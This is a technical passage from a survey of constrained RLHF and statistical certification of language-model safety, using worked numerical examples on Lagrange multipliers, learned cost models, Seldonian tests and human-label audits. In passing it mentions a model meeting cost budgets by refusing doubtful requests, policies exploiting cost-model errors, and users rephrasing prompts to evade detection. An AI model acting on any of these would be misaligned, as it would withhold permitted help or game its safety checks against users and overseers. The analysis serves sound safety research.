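J_c(π) = b + ξ + [J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π)].

Most of the mathematics in this field is about making ξ small. More optimisation cannot shrink the bracketed term, which is the gap between true and learned cost. Some theorems bound this gap under assumptions about the data, and others do not account for it.

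### A price on cost

The usual method replaces the constraint with a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the budget. Training then maximises the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_ĉ(π) − b).

After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_ĉ(π) − b)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

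For the delivery robot, moving cautiously costs 2 per run and earns 40, and moving fast costs 10 and earns 60. Suppose the learned budget is 8. Moving fast is better when λ is below 2.5, and moving cautiously is better when λ is above 2.5. If λ starts at 2.4 and α is 0.1, the robot moves fast and exceeds the budget by 2, which raises λ to 2.6. It then moves cautiously, which lowers λ to 2.0. Three fast rounds bring λ back to 2.6, and the cycle repeats.

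No single round produces the best policy, because moving fast breaks the budget and moving cautiously leaves most of it unused. But over each cycle of four rounds the average cost is exactly 8 and the average reward is 55, the highest possible. This holds more generally. The update raises λ by at least α times the violation in each round, so adding up K rounds gives

average violation ≤ (λ after K rounds − λ at the start) / (αK).

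For the robot this is at most 2/K, or 0.02 after 100 rounds.

The argument works only if λ stays bounded. Slater's condition, that some policy π_s stays under the budget by a margin ρ > 0, limits the optimal price λ\*. The best policy π\* maximises the Lagrangian at that price, so

J_r(π\*) ≥ J_r(π_s) + λ\*·ρ, and therefore λ\* ≤ (J_r(π\*) − J_r(π_s)) / ρ.

The cautious policy has a slack of 6, so λ\* ≤ (55 − 40)/6 = 2.5, which is the exact value of λ\*. If no policy meets the budget, λ rises without limit.

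Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that a language model can easily satisfy a cost constraint with slack by refusing to answer anything doubtful. This holds for the true cost but may not hold for the learned cost. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF cost model scored a response as unsafe even though it refused to help with social engineering and called it dangerous and unethical.

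The price also responds only to the learned cost. If ĉ assigns a harm a cost of zero, no value of λ discourages it.

### Limiting each update

Good average behaviour doesn't protect people near a robot that learns in the real world, since the robot above breaks its budget in three rounds out of four. Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation algorithm tries to stay within the budget at every update. It considers only policies that are within a small average KL divergence δ of the current one and whose predicted cost is within the budget. Among those, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward.

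The prediction assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one, which is slightly wrong. The paper gives a worst-case bound on the resulting overshoot. In the earlier example with δ = 0.01, that bound was 14, on a budget of 10. The bound is proportional to the square root of δ, the limit on each update, so reducing it to 1.4 requires making δ 100 times smaller.

The theorem bounds the true cost only because it assumes that the algorithm observes that cost at every step. It uses no preference data, so it needs no assumption about how well such data cover the policy's behaviour. If engineers substitute a learned cost, the theorem bounds the expected learned cost J_ĉ instead, and smaller policy updates don't reduce the cost model's error.

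### A bound for the final policy

Latham and Moharrami analyse learned preferences and constrained optimisation together, for a language model that gives one response to each prompt. Their constraint keeps a learned score above a floor, which is the same as keeping a cost below a budget. They keep the assumptions of the linear theory (true scores that are weighted sums of known features, Bradley–Terry choices, and independent comparisons that vary in every feature direction), with B as the limit on the length of the weight vectors. They add three more:

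- The reference policy gives every possible response a positive probability.
- Some policy meets the constraint with slack.
- The designer knows the distribution of prompts and can compute exact averages over prompts and responses.

The budget must also use the same zero point as the true cost, and comparisons alone don't determine that zero point. Under these assumptions, the confidence bound for linear models gives a number ε such that, with high probability, the learned cost is within ε of the true cost for every prompt and response. Another number, ε_r, bounds the error in the learned reward in the same way.

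The objective includes a KL penalty with weight β. This gives the best policy at each price a closed form:

π_λ(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp([r̂(x,a) − λ·ĉ(x,a)] / β).

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference policy gives equally often. The detailed answer has a learned reward of 0.3 and a learned cost of 0.2, and the cautious answer has 0 for both. With β = 0.3 and λ = 0, the optimised policy gives the detailed answer 73 per cent of the time, so its expected learned cost is 0.146. Raising λ to 1.5 lowers the share to 50 per cent and the expected learned cost to 0.1. The KL penalty makes the policy shift gradually as λ changes, unlike the robot, which jumped between extremes.

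This makes it possible to bound the violation of the final policy instead of an average over rounds. Let M be an upper limit on how fast the learned cost can fall as λ rises. The algorithm starts at λ = 0 and raises λ by the current violation divided by M, a step too small to overshoot the right price. The violation therefore shrinks at every step. If it is v after T steps, each earlier step raised the price by at least v/M, and the price still has at least v/M to go. The right price is thus at least (T+1)·v/M. If Λ is an upper limit on that price, then v ≤ MΛ/(T+1), and the true cost satisfies

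true violation ≤ ε + MΛ/(T+1).

In the two-answer example with a budget of 0.1, M is 0.033, and Slater's bound, computed from the learned scores, gives Λ = 3.9. After 100 steps, the optimisation term is at most 0.0013. If ε = 0.02, the true cost can exceed the budget by up to 0.0213, almost all of it from error in the cost model.

### Guaranteeing feasibility

Latham and Moharrami also give a conservative version, which guarantees that the policy satisfies the true constraint with the same high probability. It tightens the budget on the learned cost to b − ε and finds the penalty weight on that cost by bisection. The algorithm keeps two weights, a lower one whose policy exceeds the tightened budget and a higher one whose policy meets it. At each step it tests the midpoint, which replaces the lower weight if its policy exceeds the tightened budget and the higher weight otherwise. The algorithm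 returns the policy for the higher weight, so the policy meets the tightened budget however early the search stops.

With the budget tightened to 0.08, the search ends at a Lagrange multiplier of about 2.11, and the policy gives the detailed answer 40 per cent of the time. If both answers cost 0.02 more than predicted, the policy's true expected cost is exactly 0.1.

Sometimes no policy has a learned cost below the tightened budget. The algorithm then stops without returning a policy, because it can't certify one, unless the budget was already met with a Lagrange multiplier of zero. A true slack of more than 2ε guarantees that some policy has a learned cost below the tightened budget.

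The safety margin reduces reward. Compared with the best policy under the true constraint, the loss in reward (including the KL penalty) is at most

min(2ε_r, ε_r²/(2β)) + 2λε,

where λ is the final price, plus a term whose limit halves with each bisection step. Errors in the learned reward matter little, because the KL penalty stops the policy from reacting strongly to small differences. For ε_r = 0.02 their contribution is at most 0.0007, compared with 0.084 from the margin. If the learned scores happen to be exactly right, the actual loss in the example is 0.036.

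With N comparisons, the reward model's contribution to the error shrinks like 1/N, while the cost model's shrinks more slowly, like 1/√N. This favours labels about harm if a designer can choose which labels to buy.

Assuming exact averages is reasonable when the policy chooses from a short list of candidate answers, but it is a strong assumption for free-form text, where engineers can only estimate averages from samples. Bisection relies on knowing whether the learned cost is above or below the target, and a noisy estimate can easily get this wrong near the target. Latham and Moharrami also note that the guarantee covers the average over the assumed prompts. It doesn't cover each prompt or response, or a change in what users ask.

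### What the bound gives on real data

Latham and Moharrami also trained a policy with the linear models they had fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF. They reversed the usual roles and maximised safety subject to a minimum helpfulness. For each prompt, the policy could only choose between the two responses in the dataset. They set the minimum so that the policy had to close 70 per cent of the gap in learned helpfulness between the reference policy and a policy that always picks the more helpful response.

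The reference policy fell short of this floor by 0.2394. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006, and it was zero on about 7,000 test comparisons. The learned safety score also improved, from −1.90 to −1.60.

These figures all come from the fitted models used in training. Latham and Moharrami caution that the figures don't measure true welfare or show that the policy meets the constraint in the wider population. A shortfall of zero on the test set means the policy also meets the constraint on new prompts, as measured by the fitted model. That result concerns ξ, not the bracket. The experiment also used a step-size rule that the theorem doesn't cover.

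Latham and Moharrami do not report ε for this experiment, but their formulas determine it. With B = 116, roughly the length of the longest fitted weight vector, the confidence bound exceeds 10^99. The formula caps ε at 2B because the true and learned scores both lie between −B and B, so ε is 232. This is almost 1,000 times the shortfall of 0.24 that training closed.

The conservative version wouldn't help either, because it would stop without returning a policy. It would raise the floor for helpfulness from −0.65 to about 231, and no learned score can be higher than 116. The theorem therefore provides no information about whether the trained policy is helpful or safe.

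The theory does better on synthetic problems, where its assumptions hold by construction. With 100 prompts, ten responses to each and scores that are linear in the features, the true violation approached zero as the number of comparisons grew to 3,000.

### Training for helpfulness first, then safety

Because exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), engineers can reach the closed-form policy in two stages. They train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the new reference policy and train it for safety with a KL weight of β/λ. With exact optimisation and the right λ, this gives the same policy as training for both at once. Wachi and colleagues call this method SACPO. It can use direct preference optimisation (DPO) at both stages.

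Their theorem concerns the true safety score. Provided that the trained policy meets the learned constraint, its true shortfall is at most

E[u · exp(2Γ/β)], averaged over the responses of the best policy π\*.

Here u is the allowance for error in the learned safety score, computed from the same kind of confidence ellipsoid as in the linear theory. Γ is the sum of the allowance for reward, λ\* times the allowance for safety, and B·|λ\* − λ|, where λ is the multiplier the engineers used. The data therefore have to cover only the best policy, but the exponential factor can be enormous.

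Suppose both allowances are 0.02 everywhere, λ\* = 1 and β = 0.1, a value from the experiments. If the engineers use exactly λ\*, the factor is 2.2 and the bound is 0.045. If their value is off by 0.5 and B = 1, the factor is about 49,000 and the bound is useless.

The exponential appears because the proof converts an average over the trained policy into an average over π\*. Engineers who have the trained policy can skip this step and average u over its own responses, which gives a bound of 0.02 for any weight on the cost penalty. The theorem is more useful before training, when engineers can use it to decide which responses the data should cover.

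SACPO has no procedure for finding λ\*. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for λ, or averaged the weights of a helpful model and a deliberately over-cautious one. They compared models by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, and used 83 adversarial prompts to test safety. Their models did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but win rates don't measure whether a policy meets a stated limit on average harm.

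### Measuring harm with fresh labels

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that the error in SACPO's Lagrange multiplier, λ, could be unbounded, and propose a way to learn λ. They first train a model for helpfulness with DPO. In each later round, they fit a policy to the harm comparisons at the current λ, sample its responses and ask several people whether each response is unsafe. They use log-odds to convert each response's share of "unsafe" answers into a cost, then raise or lower λ based on the average cost.

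Here the price responds to human judgements of the policy's own output instead of a learned cost. The theorem bounds the true expected cost, assuming that people label a response unsafe with probability σ(c), as in Safe RLHF. The bound has three parts:

- an optimisation error that shrinks like 1/√K over K rounds;
- a labelling error that shrinks with more responses and more labels for each;
- a term for how well the comparisons cover both the best policy and every policy that training passes through.

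Fresh labels do not remove the need for coverage, because the policy still learns from the old comparisons which responses are harmful. Suppose the comparisons miss a certain harm, and the policy starts causing it. The fresh labels would at least show the engineers that the true cost is too high, and λ would rise. But a higher λ would discourage the responses marked as harmful in the comparisons, not the ones causing the problem.

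With costs between −1 and 1 and a well-chosen initial penalty weight, the optimisation error after K rounds of fine-tuning is roughly 2/√K, ignoring a constant factor, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 400 rounds. The algorithm returns one of the K policies at random, and the guarantee covers the average over that draw, so an individual policy may exceed the cost limit.

Having too few labels can also make a cost estimate infinite. People should call a response with a true cost of −3 unsafe about 5 per cent of the time, so with ten labels there is a 62 per cent chance that nobody does. The estimated cost is the log-odds of the share of "unsafe" labels, which is minus infinity when that share is zero. Engineers would have to cap such estimates or collect many more labels.

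A bigger obstacle is that the analysis gives every prompt-response pair its own feature, so a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. The error terms grow with the square root of the number of pairs, which is astronomically large for free-form text. Du and colleagues also prove a bound without the coverage term for a version that collects new comparisons and deliberately explores unfamiliar responses, but that bound still depends on the number of pairs.

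In practice, they considered repeated human labelling too expensive. One version of their method fixes λ at a value between 1 and 4, and another adjusts it with a published cost model. Their main results also come from learned reward and cost models. The experiments therefore lack the step that connects the theorem to the true cost.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues avoid adjusting the price at all. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, maximises

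J_r(π) − λ·max(J_ĉ(π) − b, 0)

with a fixed λ. Unlike the Lagrangian, this objective gives no credit for staying further under the budget. The difference matters for the robot with a learned budget of 8. At λ = 3, the Lagrangian is 54 for moving fast, 58 for moving cautiously and 55 for the ideal mixture, so training chooses the cautious policy and wastes most of the budget. With the fixed penalty, the values are 54, 40 and 55, and the ideal mixture wins.

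According to their theorem, if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/t, the best policy under this objective exceeds the budget by at most t. The proof is that a larger violation would incur a penalty of more than R_max, making the policy's total negative.

This assumes that the best policy within the budget has a non-negative reward, which isn't one of the theorem's stated conditions. Suppose a safe response has reward −1 and cost 0, an unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 0.9, the budget is 0 and t = 0.5. The theorem's formula gives λ = 2. Always giving the unsafe response then scores 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, higher than the safe response's −1, although it exceeds the budget by 0.9. Doubling the penalty to 2R_max/t fixes the proof.

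Slater's condition gives a better way to choose λ. By the definition of λ\*, every policy satisfies

J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π\*) + λ\*·(J_ĉ(π) − b).

If λ is larger than λ\*, any policy over the budget therefore scores worse than π\*, so the best policy has no violation. For the robot, any λ above 2.5 is enough. The theorem's formula gives a λ of 600 to keep the violation below 0.1, taking R_max as 60 per run.

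In theory, raising λ beyond this point doesn't change the best policy. In one of their experiments, however, a penalty of 30 kept every response on the safe side of the learned limit but made many responses much less helpful, possibly because training estimates the average cost from small batches. A batch's average can exceed the limit by chance even when the policy's overall average doesn't.

"Certifiable" refers to the learned cost. The theorem needs no coverage assumption because it doesn't involve data, and it would hold even for a cost model that gave every response a cost of zero. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

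Pandit and colleagues add a check when the model is in use. The model generates N candidate responses, and a rule selects the one with the highest reward minus λ·max(ĉ − b, 0), where ĉ is the learned cost and b is the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the selected response exceeds the limit by at most t. This bound applies to each selected response, not just to the average, but it covers only the learned cost. If 30 per cent of candidates are within the limit, ten candidates will all exceed it about 3 per cent of the time.

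### When safe responses offset harmful ones

Suppose 90 per cent of a model's responses have a cost of −3 and 10 per cent have a cost of +20. The average is −0.7, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is very harmful. Because the constraint is satisfied, Lagrangian training lowers λ towards zero and gives more weight to helpfulness. The share of harmful responses can then rise to 13 per cent before the average reaches the limit. If training also lowers the cost of the safe responses to −10, perhaps by adding more warnings, the share can reach one third.

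This would happen even if the cost model were perfect. The fixed penalty of Pandit and colleagues doesn't prevent it, because they compare the average cost with the limit before applying the maximum. Their costs are probabilities, so they are never negative, but responses below the limit can still offset those above it. With a limit of 0.5, for instance, a model passes if 60 per cent of its responses score 0.1 and 40 per cent score 0.95.

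The rectified penalty of Peng and colleagues applies the maximum to each response before averaging.

| Costs of the responses | Average cost | Maximum after averaging | Maximum before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at −3, 10% at +20 | −0.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 90% at −1, 10% at +20 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| All at +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top two rows contain the same harmful responses, and only the rectified penalty gives them the same score. It also ranks both as worse than a model whose responses are all slightly over the limit.

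In each training step, Peng and colleagues split the model's responses by whether the learned cost is above zero. Responses at or below zero affect the update only through their reward, so there is no benefit to lowering their cost further. For the others, the update subtracts λ times the cost. They tested this rectified penalty on their model that met the limit on average cost even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the ordinary constraint didn't make the model safer, while the rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses. These results also relied on the learned cost model to classify responses as safe or unsafe.

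The error bounds carry over to rectified costs. For any two numbers, max(c, 0) and max(ĉ, 0) differ by no more than c and ĉ do, so a uniform error of ε gives

E[max(c, 0)] ≤ E[max(ĉ, 0)] + ε.

Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero, because the average of non-negative costs can't be below zero. The bound on λ\* therefore no longer applies. With a KL penalty, no finite λ can bring the expected cost down to zero either, because the closed-form policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, including those with positive cost. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to requiring ĉ ≤ 0 for every response, but this relies on letting λ go to infinity.

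A small positive limit allows some responses to have a positive predicted cost. If the average of max(ĉ, 0) is at most 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the average of max(c, 0) is at most 0.12. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.6 per cent of responses can then have a true cost of 20 or more.

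## What does a safety test after training certify?

A safety test certifies the average of the quantity it measures, for inputs like those in the test. A test that averages a cost model's scores can show only that the policy meets the learned constraint. Certifying the true expected cost requires people to judge the trained policy's own behaviour. A few thousand judgements are often enough, and the resulting bound requires no assumptions about coverage or the training process.

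### Returning a policy only if it passes

Most training methods return a policy even when the data give little reason to think it is safe. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed that an algorithm should be allowed to return no policy instead. They call such algorithms Seldonian.

The user chooses a failure probability δ and a measure g of bad behaviour, scaled so that a policy π is acceptable if g(π) ≤ 0. For a cost budget, g(π) = J_c(π) − b. If D is the data and a(D) is what the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

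Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train one candidate that should earn a high reward and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The split avoids the problem of selecting among many noisy estimates, because the test uses data that played no part in choosing the candidate.

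UMass' *AI Safety* website explains that an algorithm may find no solution because the user's requirement is impossible to meet or because there is too little data for the confidence requested. The designer can then collect more data or keep the policy already in use. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else has already trained.

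Thomas and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. The constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than the current one did. A standard algorithm often returned policies that broke this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it found better policies with one to five months of data. This test measured the true cost, because the simulator reported blood sugar directly.

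δ limits the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that is too likely to cause harm. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), distinguishes this from the probability that a policy causes harm, which δ doesn't limit. δ also doesn't limit the share of over-budget policies among those that pass, because returning no policy counts as a success. If engineers test 95 candidates that are barely over budget and 5 that are well within it, with δ = 0.05, about 5 of the 95 pass by chance, so about half of the policies that pass are over budget.

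### What HC-RLHF's test measures

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this scheme to language models. As in Safe RLHF, they fit a reward model and a cost model C to separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. They then train a candidate under an inflated version of the constraint:

mean of C + K · (standard deviation of C) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit on cost and

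K = 4·t/√B + 2·t′/√n.

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch and n is the number reserved for the safety test. t and t′ are the 1 − δ quantiles of Student's t distribution for samples of those sizes. The first term allows for noise in the batch average, and the second allows for the margin that will be used in the test. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

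In the experiments, each processor held B = 32 responses. With that B, δ = 0.1 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.97. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5 and τ = 0, the candidate's average cost must be −4.8 or lower.

The test itself is less demanding. It scores fresh responses from the candidate and accepts the candidate if

mean of C + t′ · (standard deviation of C)/√n ≤ τ.

In the example the margin is only 0.1, so a candidate that satisfied the training constraint should pass easily.

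The theorem states that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. To return an unsafe model, the algorithm must compute an upper bound of at most τ for a model whose average cost exceeds τ. The upper bound is then below the average cost, which happens with probability at most δ if the t-test is valid. The t-test requires independent responses and a normally distributed sample mean. Thomas and colleagues would call the algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relied on the central limit theorem for normality, which would then hold only approximately. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality can replace the t-test if costs have known limits.

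"Unsafe" in this theorem means that E[C] exceeds τ. Each data point in the test is a score C(x,y) from the learned cost model, and the proof uses the fact that the average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of E[C]. So the certified quantity is the mean learned cost. For the true cost c, the theorem gives only this: with probability at least 1 − δ, any policy π that the algorithm returns satisfies

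J_c(π) ≤ τ + E[c − C], averaged over the responses of π.

The last term, the same bracket as before, is the model's average underestimate under the final policy, and a larger test doesn't reduce it. If the model underestimates the policy's cost by 0.5 on average, raising n from 4,000 to 400,000 shrinks the statistical margin in the example from 0.1 to 0.01 but leaves the 0.5 unchanged. A policy that gives only responses from the rare region always passes with τ = 0, because all its learned costs are 0.

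*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the goal of such work as keeping harmful responses below a target threshold. But the theorem bounds an average score, so very low scores on other responses can offset the scores of harmful ones.

Chittepu and colleagues also left out Safe RLHF's safe-or-unsafe labels and used comparisons alone, so nothing fixes the zero point of the scores.

Even with those labels, a cost model marks some unsafe responses as safe, and a test based on its scores would count them as successes. Pandit and colleagues had an expert check 94 responses that a Safe RLHF cost model had marked as safe, and the expert judged 8 of them unsafe.

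### No failures in 30 trials

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, starting from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and resampling 1,000 training examples each time. Every candidate passed the safety test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset.

If the trials were independent, 30 successes in 30 trials would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5 per cent, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. That is just below the promised 10 per cent. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. No candidate was over the limit, so the experiment couldn't show whether the test would catch one that was.

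Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits on a model with 3 billion parameters, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. They did a single run at each limit, which they acknowledge can't establish a failure rate. The results do fit the methods' designs, since HC-RLHF targets a cost well below the limit and Safe RLHF targets the limit itself.

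Both experiments used the learned cost to decide whether a model was safe. In a separate check on 100 prompts, a GPT-4 model rated HC-RLHF's response as more harmless than Safe RLHF's 46 times and less harmless 29 times. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but it is not a bound on expected cost.

### Certifying the true cost

To certify the true cost, engineers can keep the same test and replace the scores with human labels. They sample n fresh responses from the final policy and ask people to rate the harm of each between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

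J_c(π) ≤ (average label) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For a margin of 0.02 and 95 per cent confidence, n must be at least ln(20)/(2 × 0.02²), or 3,745. With a budget of 0.1, the policy passes if its average label is at most 0.08.

This is about 13,000 times fewer labels than the 49 million comparisons that the linear theory required for a uniform error of 0.02. The test needs fewer because it estimates one average for one policy, while the uniform bound has to hold for every input and every policy. The test also doesn't need a cost model, a coverage assumption or a zero point inferred from comparisons. But it can only accept or reject a finished policy, so engineers still need a cost model to train one.

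The same number of judgements is enough to test a robot. With γ = 0.99, engineers can stop each run with probability 0.01 after every step and have someone judge only the final step. That step is a random draw from ν_π, so 3,745 judgements bound the average cost per step to within 0.02 and the total cost to within 2. However, the robot has to act for about 100 steps per run and can do real harm during the test if the environment is real, whereas people can judge a language model's responses before any user sees them.

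### Correcting model scores with a few labels

Engineers can often reach the same precision with fewer human labels by using the cost model's scores as well. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large sample that only a model has scored with a small one that people have labelled too. With N scored responses, n labelled ones and human labels Y, the estimate of the true cost is

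(average of ĉ over the N responses) + (average of Y − ĉ over the n responses).

The first part estimates J_ĉ(π). The second estimates J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π), the bracket that the earlier bounds had to limit by assumption. The estimate is correct on average however bad the cost model is. A 95 per cent upper bound adds

1.645 · √( s²(Y − ĉ)/n + s²(ĉ)/N ),

where s² is the sample variance. If the model is accurate, Y − ĉ varies much less than Y does, and the margin is smaller than with human labels alone.

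As an example, a classifier scores 100,000 responses from the final policy, with a cost of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and flags 6.5 per cent. People label another 1,000 responses, with these results:

| | People judge it harmful | People judge it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 60 | 5 |
| Classifier doesn't flag it | 30 | 905 |

The correction is (30 − 5)/1,000 = 0.025, so the estimated true cost is 0.065 + 0.025 = 0.09. Adding the margin of 0.0097 gives an upper bound of 0.0997, just under a budget of 0.1. The 1,000 human labels alone give the same estimate but an upper bound of 0.105, so the policy would fail. Matching the 0.0097 margin with human labels alone would take about 2,300 of them.

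The classifier must be fixed before people label the test sample, so engineers can't reuse labels that helped to fit it. The test is still valid even though training optimised the policy against the same classifier, because the labelled responses come from the optimised policy and the correction therefore includes any errors that training exploited. Labelling the reference policy's responses instead would miss those errors.

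Poor scores can make the margin larger than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying ĉ by a weight λ (unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier) in both parts of the formula. Setting λ = 0 ignores the scores, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, so engineers can choose the weight that gives the smallest variance. In the example, that weight is about 0.89 and hardly changes the result. A classifier that gave every response a score of 0 would save no labels.

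The measured reduction in human labels is moderate. In one set of tests in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), between 129 and 185 human labels combined with model predictions gave intervals at least as narrow as those from about 300 human labels alone.

The method also assumes that unlabelled examples are plentiful, which is true for a language model that can easily generate 100,000 responses. *PERRY* (2025) explains that evaluating a sequential policy from old data is harder, because engineers have to generate both the runs and their total rewards. They then have to use the labelled runs to correct errors in the simulated dynamics as well as in the scores.

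### Estimating how often the judge is wrong

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same two samples differently. From the labelled sample they estimate how often an automated judge flags harmful responses (its true positive rate, TPR) and harmless ones (its false positive rate, FPR). If the limit on the true failure rate is α, the corresponding limit on the share of flagged responses is

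FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α.

This limit is then lowered to allow for uncertainty in both rates. In the example, the TPR is 60/90, or 67 per cent, and the FPR is 5/910, or 0.5 per cent. The limit of 0.1 becomes 0.0716, then 0.0626 after the allowance for uncertainty. The classifier's flag rate was 0.065, which is above 0.0626, so the policy fails, although it passed with prediction-powered inference on the same data.

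This matches the experiments of Feng and colleagues, who tested the language model Alpaca-7B on safety data with two automated judges, among other cases. When the judge was reliable, their test passed more of the acceptable models than a test using only human labels, but prediction-powered inference usually did better still. They accept this weaker performance because their method shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps engineers choose a better one.

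Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the theorem limits the probability of passing an unsafe model to the chosen level plus an error term. That error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample sizes, and the theorem doesn't state the constant. In the example, only 90 labelled responses are harmful, and 1/√90 is about 0.11, so the extra error could be larger than the 5 per cent level. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases.

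### Testing until something passes

A designer whose candidate policy fails the test will usually train another. In a test at 95 per cent confidence, a policy that is barely over budget has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing. If ten such policies are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40 per cent. Using fresh labels for every candidate doesn't prevent this, because each test is another opportunity for error.

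A union bound keeps the total failure probability at or below 0.05 when engineers test several candidates. If they plan at most ten tests, they can give each one a failure probability of 0.005, which raises the number of labels per candidate from 3,745 to 6,623. If they don't know how many tests they will run, they can give test k a failure probability of 0.05/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to at most 0.05, and the tenth test then needs about 9,600 labels.

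The same applies to choosing an automated judge. Feng and colleagues warn that using the test's labels to pick the judge raises the risk of passing an unsafe model. They recommend a separate validation set or a correction like the one above.

### Harms too rare to sample

A margin of 0.02 is too wide for a harm that must occur less than once in 10,000 responses. Engineers can instead count harmful responses and use the exact binomial bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses among n is (1 − p)ⁿ, and n must be large enough to make this at most 0.05.

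| Rate to rule out | Labels needed if none is harmful | Labels needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, a billion responses a day would include 100,000 harmful ones.

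They forecast such risks by measuring the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, even if the query didn't produce it when tried. They find that −log p for the most dangerous query tends to fall by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the most dangerous of 100 queries has p = 0.001 and the most dangerous of 1,000 has p = 0.01, −log p has dropped from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more drops of a third give a forecast of p = 0.13 for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries.

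In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. They can therefore predict a problem that an ordinary test would miss, but they are not upper bounds. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to only the ten highest values, so the forecast depends on which queries are in the test. The method also needs an automatic way to recognise the behaviour. Most of these experiments used the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is itself a stand-in for harm.

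### Labellers who miss harm, and prompts that change

Human labels can also differ from the true cost. If people miss one harmful response in five and never flag a harmless one, a certified rate of 10 per cent allows a true rate of up to 12.5 per cent. Adding labellers can correct random mistakes, but not mistakes they all share. Feng and colleagues caution that a certificate inherits any bias in the human labels. They leave disagreement between labellers, which is common in judgements of safety, to future work.

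The certificate also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose 2 per cent of test prompts ask for dangerous instructions and the model complies with half of them, so the average cost is 0.01. If the share of such prompts rises to 30 per cent after release, the average cost rises to 0.15, although the model hasn't changed.

Engineers can protect against changes in the mix of prompts by testing each category separately. If the average cost is within budget in every category, it is within budget for any mix of them. With ten categories, a margin of 0.02 and 95 per cent confidence that all ten results hold, this takes about 66,000 labels in total. This works only if the prompts within each category stay the same.

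That assumption fails when users choose prompts to cause harm. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase requests to evade detection, and their guarantee assumes that this doesn't happen. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, however rare it was in the test. If that prompt produces a harmful response 1 per cent of the time, sending it 100 times gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful response.

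## How do policies trained on learned costs fare under the true cost?

In three simulated navigation tasks, policies trained on a standard preference-based cost model exceeded their true budgets by 20 to 35 per cent. Researchers can measure this gap in a simulator because its designers wrote the true cost function. Nobody has such a function for language models, so researchers rely on judgements by people or other models.

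### Six robot tasks with a hidden cost function

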